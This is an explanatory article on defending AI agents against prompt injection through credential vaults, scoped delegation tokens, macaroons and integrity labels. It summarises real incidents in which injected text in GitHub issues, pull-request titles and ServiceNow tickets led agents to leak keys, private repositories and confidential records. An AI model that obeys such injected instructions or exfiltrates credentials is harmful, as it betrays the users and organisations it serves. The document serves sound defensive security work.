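Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company built a broker for its hosted agents. In the first version, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With those tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but decided that this would rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, it moved the tokens for outside tools to a vault that can't be reached from the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy uses the session's token to fetch the matching credential from the vault,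 then calls the service.

For git, Anthropic's system instead uses a repository's access token to copy the code when the sandbox starts, and adds the token to the local git remote, the setting that tells git where to send changes. Claude can then push and pull without handling the token. The safety of this depends on how the token is added, because git can store it as part of the remote's address, in a file that code in the sandbox could read.

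According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, sandboxes on a developer's own computer give programs a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, while the real key stays on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. When a program sends an encrypted request to an approved domain, a proxy writes the real key into the appropriate header, one of the labelled lines before a web request's contents. If an attacker gets the agent to post its key on another site, only the placeholder appears there.

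The proxy has to decrypt each request before it can add a key, and this requires extra certificates. Anthropic suggests a custom tool as an alternative. The agent calls the tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request, so nobody has to intercept encrypted traffic. But someone has to write a tool for each service the agent uses.

### Brokers that offer only narrow operations

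A general-purpose proxy gives the agent a lot of freedom in composing requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) argues that an agent could redirect these requests, alter their contents or smuggle credentials through loosely checked fields. The paper's broker issues capabilities much like those Hardy favoured after the compiler incident. The agent states what it wants to do, with which credential and within what limits. A policy engine then grants the request, denies it or requires further approval.

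If the engine grants the request, the agent gets a handle that works only in its current session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. Each call must carry a recent timestamp, a random value the agent hasn't used before, and a higher sequence number than the previous call, so someone who records a call can't replay it later.

For web requests, the handle fixes the method, the host and the path. CapSeal limits the request's size and rejects authorisation headers that the agent supplies, a rule that would also have stopped the attacker's key in the Cowork file theft. It then checks the contents against a schema that lists the permitted fields and their data types. In Jin and colleagues' example, the agent can send a chat request to one address at one service and do nothing else there.

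A secret broker can do more than hide a key, as SSH, the standard way to run commands on another machine, shows. Docker can connect a sandbox to the host program that holds the user's SSH keys. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy a key, but it can request signatures and use them to log in wherever the key works and the network rules allow. Jin and colleagues reject this arrangement because its misuse is hard to limit. Their broker runs the remote command itself. In one of their examples, it fixes the beginning of the command, allows at most three arguments and returns no more than 2,048 bytes. The broker also checks the server's own key, so an attacker can't substitute another machine under the same name. Existing workflows that rely on forwarded SSH access have to change to use this broker.

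### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

An ordinary broker still stores bearer credentials, which anyone who breaks into it can use elsewhere. Ganesan's design replaces most of these credentials with adapted passkeys, which people use to log in without passwords. A passkey's private key typically stays in secure hardware, which signs a challenge from the website. The signature also covers the website's address, which the browser supplies, so a fraudulent site can't obtain a signature that works at the real one.

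In the Agent Authenticator, a separate program keeps a hardware-bound key for each combination of agent and service. The runtime, which launches the agent and owns its network connections, reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can request an action but can't choose the address that gets signed. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with that key.

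A person also uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, any actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Ganesan compared the design with five documented incidents, two of which involve GitHub issues (reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes).

| Incident | What happened | Ganesan's expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
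| GitHub MCP injection (2025) | A malicious issue led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories | Contained, because the mandate names the repositories the agent may use |
| Comment and Control (2026) | A crafted pull-request title made coding agents reveal secrets from their environment | Blocked, because the environment contains no secrets |
| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Crafted branch names sent out tokens, and project settings bypassed trust prompts | Contained, because the checks run outside the agent |
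| Nx "s1ngularity" (2025) | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used AI tools installed there to search for secrets | Blocked, because there are no credentials on disk |
| Shai-Hulud worm (2025–2026) | A worm stole tokens and published itself in packages that its victims maintained | Blocked, because a person must approve each publication |

In the Comment and Control attack, as Techzine describes it, a researcher named Guan opened a pull request whose title contained instructions. Anthropic's security-review agent ran the commands and posted its own API key and a GitHub token as "findings" in a comment. Google's agent published its key in a similar way. Blocking unknown destinations would not have helped, because the secrets left through GitHub, where the agents had to post their results.

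The Codex case in BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* had a more conventional cause, a flaw that let attackers insert commands. OpenAI issued a first fix within a week of the report in December 2025. At the end of January it also limited the GitHub token's access, which reduces the damage a similar flaw could do.

Ganesan has not built a full Agent Authenticator, so the outcomes in the table are judgements about a design. In the GitHub MCP incident, the agent misused access it already had, so protecting its keys in hardware would not have helped. Only the mandate's list of repositories would have. The prediction for the worm assumes that people read what they approve, and Ganesan concedes that approval fatigue is a risk. Desktop operating systems generally can't prove which process asked for a signature, so the authenticator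 relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat.

### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues built a prototype of CapSeal and ran a small test, although their abstract mentions only an evaluation plan. When prompts asked for an API key, two baseline systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. This result shows little more than that the software works as designed, because an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have.

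The remaining security tests don't show whether CapSeal helps, because no system, including the baselines, leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised request. The zero for unauthorised requests is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The speed measurements are more useful. In tests on local servers, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. Over the internet, that delay would be negligible compared with the time the request itself takes.

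Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They work for Corvic, which makes the broker. They ran code in the product's sandbox with access to a single connector, first for FRED, an economic data service, and then for GitHub. They evaluated 16 probes in seven categories and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand.

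Some probes searched the sandbox's environment variables and 12 common file locations for the credential. Others sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached the key. The team also called an OpenAI address, expecting a refusal, and tried the internal addresses where programs on cloud machines can often get credentials. All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted an authenticated request from code that contained no key, and the key appeared nowhere else the team looked.

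The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the request's URL. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure, since no secret leaked, but it left only one connector with successful authentication. The probes were also fixed tests of the sandbox and did not try to hijack a model. Kenney and colleagues name an established injection benchmark as the most valuable next step. The results are good evidence that this vault kept one working key out of the sandbox on one day, and the researchers don't claim much more.

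### How brokers leak

A web service can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. If the client sends the same headers there, whoever controls the new address gets any key they contain. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-32913* records this flaw in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and OSV's *CVE-2026-49949* (2026) records a similar one in CodexBar, a companion app for coding agents. A broker that follows redirects has to check each new address against its rules before attaching a credential. Kenney and colleagues did not test this.

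An agent can also influence the route a request takes. OSV's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes a flaw in the web-request tool of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. An attacker who could steer the model might be able to route requests through their own proxy and obtain the credentials the tool had added. Keeping the credentials out of the model's context gave little protection, because the model could still influence where they were sent.

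Even an approved service may return the key, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy searches replies for custom secrets it has inserted, including several encoded forms, but it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages and can miss a secret split across fields. Varlock, a similar product, removes only exact copies from small, uncompressed text replies, according to its documentation, *Credential proxy*. A compromised agent can effectively switch this filter off by requesting compressed replies. Varlock advises users to attach a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it.

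By default, Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent. The agent could therefore start a process outside the proxy and fetch the secret from its original source, so users need a sandbox as well. Docker lets its broker obtain a secret by running a command on the host, and warns users to keep that command's files out of folders the sandbox can write to. Otherwise an agent could rewrite a file that the host later runs.

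Connectors often grant more access than the task needs. Docker's built-in GitHub entry supplies the user's token to six domains, including the one for publishing text snippets. If the token can open every repository in the company, an agent with that connector can open them too, even if it never sees the token. A broker also gathers many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which in 2024 detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for its hosted applications and advised users to replace them.

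### Stealing a key and misusing it

An attacker can use a stolen key from their own machine for everything it permits until it expires or someone revokes it. With a broker, the attacker has to keep control of the agent, every request has to pass the broker's rules, and the company can end the access by shutting down the session. The standard that Dantuluri and Sundi proposed requires stolen credentials to be useless outside their workload, and a working broker meets that requirement by never giving the agent a credential to steal. The broker does not stop the agent from making harmful requests that the rules allow.

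GitLost, a flaw that the security firm Noma Labs disclosed in July 2026, let an attacker misuse an agent's access without stealing a credential. According to GitGuardian, an automated GitHub workflow could read both public issues and private repositories, and a crafted issue steered its agent into retrieving private information. Even a perfect vault would have authenticated that request. Kenney and colleagues reach a similar view in their risk scores, which are expert judgements on a scale up to 25. They estimate that a vault cuts the risk of a credential going to the wrong site from 20 to 4, but cuts the risk from an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15.

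In the invoice example, how much harm an attacker can still do depends on the broker's rules. Suppose the broker lets the records agent run any database query and the notification agent send any email. If the hidden text in the PDF takes effect, the attacker still gets the full customer list, even though neither agent ever sees a password.

The company can start by narrowing the database connector's scope to a read-only account with access to orders but not payment histories. An argument check can require exactly one order number per request, so the records agent can't ask for the whole list. A rate limit slows down an agent that tries to copy the orders one at a time. With 20,000 customers and a limit of 60 lookups a day, the copying would take about 11 months, even if every lookup found a different customer. Better still, the agent could submit the order number and the invoice amount, and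 the broker could return only whether they match, so the agent would have no names or addresses to pass on.

Email is harder to restrict. Allowing confirmations to go only to the sender of the invoice would not stop this attack, because the attacker is the sender. The broker therefore has to control what the message contains as well as where it goes. It could use a fixed template in which the agent fills in only the invoice number. But if that field accepts any 20 characters, 60 messages a day can carry 1,200 characters, enough for about two dozen short customer records. CapSeal's schemas would have the same weakness if they checked only that a field contained text. The broker should accept only numbers that match an invoice the company has received.

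With these rules, a compromised agent can still confirm a fraudulent invoice or test guesses at order numbers, but it can't send out the customer list. The rules also make the system less flexible, because an employee who wants to know which customers ordered in June now needs a new operation, or a different agent that never handles invoices. Some employees may also have a legitimate reason to export the whole list, but if a request identifies only the records agent, the broker can't check whether one of those employees started the task.

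## Identity and delegation between agents

The broker needs to identify which program is calling, whom it is acting for, what that person has allowed it to do, and for how long. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish an employee's request for the customer list from one prompted by a hostile PDF. With a single agent, an administrator can put this information in a configuration file. In a multi-agent system, each request has to include it, because the employee talks only to the orchestrator, which calls other agents that may call more.

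Two open protocols cover parts of the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month, and describes the revision of 28 July 2026 as hardening the protocol's authorisation. The rules build on version 2.1 of the OAuth token standard. For a server that agents reach over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out this sequence:

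1. The client, which is the part of the agent's program that talks to tools, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorisation server, which issues tokens. It should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission such as `files:read`.
2. The client opens a page in the user's browser, where the user approves the access.
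3. The authorisation server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client also sends a secret that it made up at the start, to prove that it is the client that opened the page.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it each time.

The strictest rules limit each token to one server. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every server to reject tokens meant for another. A server that needs data from a further service must get a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. A malicious calendar server therefore can't use the token a user's agent sends it to read the user's files.

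The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves several authorisation decisions to whoever builds the system. Authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the same computer as the client take their credentials from the environment instead, where an agent may be able to read them. The specification recommends but doesn't require short-lived tokens, and it doesn't cover how authorisation servers decide what to approve. The tokens are bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it at the server it names until it expires.

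MCP also provides little support for chains of agents. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and may cross organisational boundaries. Yet if an orchestrator and three sub-agents share one client, the server treats them as a single caller.

Permissions in MCP tend to grow during a session. When a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects it and specifies the missing scope. A client acting for a user should request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. This is convenient for uncompromised agents, but a hijacked agent can start the same procedure by calling a tool its task doesn't require. The user can still refuse, but most people will probably approve, judging by the behavior of Claude Code's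 users.

Deployed servers often fail to meet even these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It lets an agent hand a task to another agent, even one that belongs to a different company or runs on different software. Each agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its skills, its address and how callers can authenticate. The caller sends a message, and the receiving agent can open a task that the caller can follow or cancel.

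The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. Version 1.0 also requires an authorisation check on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains, so a caller that asks for a list of tasks gets only those it has a right to see. But each implementer must decide what an authenticated caller may have the agent do and how to express a grant such as "check one order for this employee within five minutes".

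An A2A message doesn't identify the user. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the user's identity has to come from the credentials sent with the message. The caller also may not learn which other tools and agents the receiving agent uses, because A2A doesn't describe what happens inside that agent.

An agent that needs more authority partway through a task can pause and ask its caller. If the caller is also an agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The specification recommends sending the resulting credential straight to the agent that needs it. Developers can instead send it back down the chain, which exposes it to every agent on the way. In that case, the specification recommends binding the credential to the agent that asked, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting any sensitive contents.

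### Workload identity and bound tokens

Existing standards can fill many of these gaps, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine them. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and may still change, but its six authors come from companies that would have to implement it, including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The draft treats an agent as a workload that, like any other, needs an identity.

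SPIFFE is a widely used standard for workload identity, under which the records agent might have the name `spiffe://example.com/assistant/records`. The identity service can first examine the program's environment, such as the platform that started it. It then issues a short-lived credential tied to a new private key and renews the credential automatically. A program that copies the name still can't prove that it holds the key. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials.

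A token can be bound to such a key so that only its holder can use it. Two internet standards, which have RFC numbers, describe how:

- Under RFC 8705, the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token. A service that receives the token checks that the program at the other end of the connection holds the matching private key.
- Under RFC 9449, also called DPoP, the agent signs a short statement for each request that names the method and the address. The token contains a fingerprint of the key that must sign it.

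When a token is bound to a key, someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. RFC 8705 depends on an unbroken encrypted connection, but Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and load balancers often end one connection and open another. In such networks, the agent has to put proof that it holds the key in the request itself.

### Token exchange and macaroons

The orchestrator still needs a way to give the records agent part of its authority. RFC 8693 defines token exchange, in which a program presents one token and receives another. The new token can name the employee the agent acts for, the agent itself, and the agents that came before it. The authorisation server decides the new token's scope. It can grant less than the old token allowed, but token exchange doesn't by itself guarantee this, and Dantuluri and Sundi give the protocol only partial credit for narrowing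 scope.

Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that can be narrowed but never widened. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, build this into the token. A service with a secret key K creates a token that contains an identifier and a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the old signature as the key for a new one:

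s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "orders only")

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀. The next agent can add another caveat in the same way. To remove "orders only", it would need s₀, which it never received and can't work out from s₁. The service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the final signature matches.

An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the service that issued it. The service may then have no record of who holds the narrower version, which makes it harder to revoke one branch of a delegation chain. A macaroon is also a bearer credential until someone adds a caveat that binds it to a key.

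### One grant from the employee to the records agent

Let cap(n) be the set of actions allowed to the holder at step n of a chain. Attenuation then requires

cap(n+1) ⊆ cap(n)

so an agent can pass on only actions that it is itself allowed to take. Because this applies at every step, no agent can have more authority than the person at the start, however long the chain grows. A sub-agent's token also can't outlast the one it came from.

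Suppose Maria, who works in accounts, asks the office assistant at 9:30 to process the day's invoices. The scopes might look like this:

| Step | Holder | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maria | Read, change and export all customer records; read the invoice mailbox; send any email | When she signs out |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Match up to 60 order numbers against invoice amounts; read today's invoices; send the fixed confirmation to their senders | 12:00 |
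| 2 | Records agent | Match order 20417 against €1,240, once | 9:35 |

The orchestrator exchanges its token for one that works only with the records agent's key. The records agent sends that token to the broker with its request. The broker checks the signature, the key, the expiry time and the caveats, then queries the database with a password the agent never receives and returns yes or no.

The hidden text in the PDF now causes the orchestrator to tell the records agent to fetch the whole customer list. The records agent's token doesn't allow that, and the orchestrator can't get it a token that does, because exporting records is in cap(0) but not in cap(1). If Maria later needs the list for an auditor, she can start a separate task whose grant includes the export, and the company can keep the mail reader out of every such task.

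The orchestrator has no records tool of its own, but its grant has to include every permission it will pass on, so it holds the most authority of any agent in the system.

The rule also works only if software can compare two scopes. Somebody has to define permission to match one order as narrower than permission to read all orders, so that the broker can compare them. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to account for such hierarchies when they check a token.

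Maria didn't write these scopes; she only typed "process the new invoices". Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn such a request into permissions before the agent asks for them, but their draft doesn't cover how. For routine work, the company can write the grant once and reuse it. For anything unusual, a model may have to propose the scopes, which it should do before any agent in the task opens an email. PAuth, a 2026 design that Dantuluri and Sundi describe, derives limits from the user's request so that a server can check whether a value came from a legitimate step of the task or from an injection.

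### *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how well current frameworks and standards support such a chain, then built a broker to supply what was missing. Their analysis starts from four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** injected text makes an agent use authority it legitimately holds for the attacker's purpose.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
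- **Privilege escalation:** injected text makes an agent obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task needs.

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats and rate nine standards against them, based on their own reading of each specification. The nine include OpenID Connect, which handles sign-in, and Biscuit, a token that supports attenuation as macaroons do, but not A2A.

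| Requirement | What it means | Standards that can meet it fully |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Provenance | Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| R2. Attenuation | Each step can only narrow the scope | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| R3. Sender-bound credentials | A stolen token doesn't work for another program | SPIFFE, RFC 8705, RFC 9449 |
| R4. Short lifetimes | Credentials expire soon after issue | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
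| R5. Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
| R6. Revocation | Cancelling authority takes effect promptly everywhere | None |
| R7. Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain | None |
| R8. Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure makes every access decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard meets all eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi also know of no standard profile that issues, at each step, a token that is narrower, short-lived, bound to the next agent and checked outside the model. Maria's grant needs that combination.

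As a baseline, they built a simple system that gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes it unchanged to sub-agents and lets the model decide what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable without external checks. They then examined three agent toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules.

| System | Method | Token theft | Other three threats | Requirements met by default |
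|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
| MCP, revision 2026-07-28 | Read the specification | Partly protected | Vulnerable | R4 fully; five others partly |

The toolkits don't claim to be authorisation systems, and developers can add their own checks, but the finding is that the toolkits provide none by default. An audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite as independent support, reached a similar conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, none of them rechecks a model's tool call against the actual argument values before running it.

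Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings of MCP are less reliable, because their two tables disagree about three requirements. One table gives MCP partial credit for rotation and revocation but none for audit, while the other gives it partial credit only for audit. Both give full credit for short lifetimes, although the specification only recommends them. A firmer conclusion is that MCP limits which server accepts a stolen token but doesn't narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent.

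### How the broker performed

The broker is about 160 lines of Python. To delegate, an agent requests a new token from the broker, which adds caveats, binds the token to the receiving agent's identity and signs it with a secret that no agent has. Every tool call also goes through the broker. Agents can't narrow tokens by themselves as they could with macaroons, but the broker has a record of every link in the delegation chain, so when it revokes a token it can also revoke those derived from it.

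The broker blocked all four threats in the tests. However, it cannot judge intentions, so it can stop a confused deputy attack only when the attacker asks for something outside the grant.

The pair also tried 11 attacks on the broker's own design, all of which failed. These included attempts to remove a caveat, widen a scope through an exchange, delegate a token bound to another agent, and use a token whose parent had been revoked. In a further test, they let the attacker present the victim's identity, and a stolen token then worked, as they had expected. The binding therefore protects a stolen token only if the identity check stops the attacker from posing as the victim.

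The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Nobody would expect to guess a valid HMAC signature even with far more attempts, so this result mainly suggests that the code handles malformed tokens correctly.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured blast radius, the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could take, in 2,000 random delegation scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average. But the broker allows exactly what the task's grant contains, so 1.5 is just the average size of the grants in those scenarios. If they had generated tasks of 40 actions, the result would have been 40. Dantuluri and Sundi themselves stress that the limit depends on the task and not on the size of the environment. That property is valuable, and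 it follows from the design without any experiment. The count also leaves out anything the sub-agent could persuade another agent to do.

Each access decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each exchange about 5.4. A broker contacted over a network would take longer, but the delay would usually still be small compared with a language model's response time.

Dantuluri and Sundi's employer, VotalAI, hasn't released the broker's code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The tests also didn't include a live language model. Leaving one out matters less for the security claims than for usefulness, because the standard already assumes that an attacker chooses everything the model produces. An agent with permission for one or two actions may often be unable to finish its work, and the paper doesn't measure how often that happens.

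Other groups have also moved decisions outside the model. Progent, for example, applies a programmable policy to one agent's tool calls, and permissions can only narrow unless the user approves an expansion. Dantuluri and Sundi argue that such policies need trustworthy credentials, since a correct policy can still authorise the wrong agent if the credential is stolen or too broad.

### Genuine messages with injected contents

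A signature shows which program sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The orchestrator can confirm that a report came from the mail reader, but the report may still contain the attacker's demand because the mail reader copied it from the PDF. The same applies to Agent Cards, which their publishers may sign. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature confirms who signed the card and that it is intact, but not that the agent is safe.

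An attack on ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets, illustrates the difference. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, created an account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He used it to file a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into the new one. If the agent couldn't do that alone, it was to look for other agents that could.

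An administrator then asked one of ServiceNow's Now Assist agents to process the ticket. That agent's job was to read, categorise and summarise tickets. It enlisted a second agent, which could read, create and update records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

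The first agent had weaker tools than the second, but both ran with the administrator's privileges. By default, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who starts the interaction. Three other defaults let the agents find each other: the underlying model supported agent discovery, ServiceNow grouped agents in the same channel into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable.

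ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello didn't call it a bug either, describing it in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni (2025) had a reason to publicise the finding, since it launched a product to detect and block such attacks that same month. However, the account of the settings is specific enough for a ServiceNow customer to check.

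Stronger authentication between the two agents would not have prevented the attack, because both were what they claimed to be. Attenuation would have stopped this version of it. A grant to categorise one ticket would cover only reading that ticket and setting its category, so the second agent could not have received permission to open another. Costello advises putting agents in separate teams by task and having a person approve each use of a powerful tool. Separate teams are a coarser form of attenuation, since they limit which agents a hijacked one can recruit but not what those agents may do.

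### Misuse within the grant

Attenuation would also have failed if the task had been broader. If the administrator had asked the agents to check all open tickets and merge duplicates, they would have needed permission to read one ticket and write its contents into another, which is all the attacker wanted.

Maria could make the same mistake by asking the assistant, in one message, to process the invoices and send the customer list to the auditor. The orchestrator's grant then includes the export while the mail reader is opening the attacker's PDF. If the grant also fixes the auditor's address, the list can only go there. But if the assistant has to find the address in Maria's mail, the PDF's hidden text only has to supply a different one for the list to go to the wrong place, and every token in the chain will still be valid.

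The company could ban tasks that combine mail with exports, but this would hinder employees who have good reasons to combine them. These tokens alone don't let the broker adjust to what has happened during the task. The orchestrator's grant is the same at 9:34, after the mail reader has reported on the PDF, as it was at 9:30, when no agent had read anything from outside the company.

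## Treating an agent that has read untrusted data as untrusted

An access system that tracks what each agent has read can distinguish the orchestrator's state at 9:30 from its state at 9:34. Once the PDF has influenced the orchestrator, the system can withdraw the permissions an attacker would want, without having to detect the injection. This approach rests on the assumption that an attacker may control any agent that has read untrusted data. Because most invoices are legitimate, that assumption is usually wrong, which accounts for many of the approach's drawbacks.

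### The low-water mark

The rule comes from military computing in the 1970s. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which K. J. Biba wrote at MITRE for the US Air Force, focused on protecting data from corruption, whereas earlier work had mostly tried to keep it secret. Under its low-water-mark policy, a program that reads something less trustworthy than itself drops to that lower level and can no longer alter anything that ranks higher. In 1976, Dorothy Denning had arranged security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a well-defined combination, so software can work out the label of anything made from several sources.

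An integrity label records the least trusted source that has influenced an agent or a piece of data. A confidentiality label records how secret the data is. For an agent that has read items x₁ to xₙ:

integrity(agent) = min(integrity(x₁), …, integrity(xₙ))

confidentiality(agent) = max(confidentiality(x₁), …, confidentiality(xₙ))

The policy enforcement point allows an action only if the agent's integrity level meets the action's requirement and every recipient has clearance for the agent's confidentiality level. Software outside the model computes these integrity and confidentiality labels, so a compromised agent can't improve its own.

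A list of permitted readers is often more useful than a level of secrecy. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Adding a source can shorten the list but never lengthen it.

Here, "trusted" means only that no outsider has influenced the agent. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's report, points out that a program can produce bad data without having read any bad data, although it can't leak a secret it has never read. A language model can likewise invent an order number with no attacker involved.

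### Labels on the morning's invoices

Suppose Maria again combines the invoices and the auditor's customer list in one request, so the orchestrator's grant includes the export. The company lets untrusted agents match an order number and send the fixed confirmation, since the broker already restricts both, but only a trusted agent may export records. The orchestrator's labels change as it reads:

| Step | What the orchestrator reads | Its integrity afterwards | Who may receive its data |
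|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| 2 | The mail reader's report on the PDF | Untrusted | Staff and the invoice's sender |
| 3 | The records agent's answer on order 20417 | Untrusted | Staff |

The answer in step 3 comes from the company's own database, but it is untrusted because the records agent has already read a request from an untrusted orchestrator. Only staff may receive the answer, because the sender has no right to see customer records.

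Now the hidden text makes the orchestrator request the whole customer list from the records agent. The records agent's token permits the export, but the broker blocks it because the agent became untrusted when it read the request.

If the assistant had fetched the list for the auditor before opening any mail, the integrity check on the export would have run too early to help. The confidentiality check would still have stopped the theft, because the orchestrator would have been holding data that the attacker had no permission to read, and the notification agent couldn't have sent it to the attacker's address.

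The labels also block some of Maria's own work. The list has to go to the auditor before the assistant opens any mail, or as a separate task. After step 3, the orchestrator can't confirm even a genuine invoice with the supplier, because its data may go only to staff.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Labelling every item is complicated to implement. Two well-known rules of thumb provide part of the benefit and depend only on what an agent can do.

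Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. The external communication is easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link can leak data in the URL. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Their makers usually fixed the problem by blocking the external communication, but nobody does that for users who connect tools from different sources themselves.

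The trifecta describes theft, and an agent can do other kinds of harm. One with no private data and nobody to write to can still delete files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to cover any change of state as well as outside communication, and the second to cover sensitive systems as well as private data. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session. Meta gives an example of each pair:

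| Properties the agent has | Example | How the developer restricts the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Travel assistant | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it has made up |
| Untrusted input and outside action | Web research assistant | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
| Private data and outside action | Internal coding agent | A filter admits material to the agent's context according to who wrote it |

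An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person's approval. It may also switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then gain access to internal systems, if the developer permanently disables its outside communication at that point.

Both rules are easy to apply to a system diagram, and they would have flagged many of the attacks described so far. But they can be too strict, because they count an agent with mailbox access as exposed even if it hasn't opened a message, whereas the low-water-mark rule restricts it only once it has. They can also be too lenient. The research assistant in the table has no private data, but if hijacked it could still fill in web forms with spam, a harm that Meta leaves outside its rule's scope. Meta's rule also applies to one agent at a time,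 so each of the office assistant's three tool-using agents passes even though together they have all three properties.

### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a more precise version at Microsoft. Their system, FIDES, puts labels on individual pieces of data as well as on the agent's conversation. It works like this:

1. A tool returns its result with a label on each field, such as the sender and the body of an email.
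2. FIDES compares each label with that of the conversation so far. If showing a field to the planner (the model that chooses the next action) would worsen the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name.
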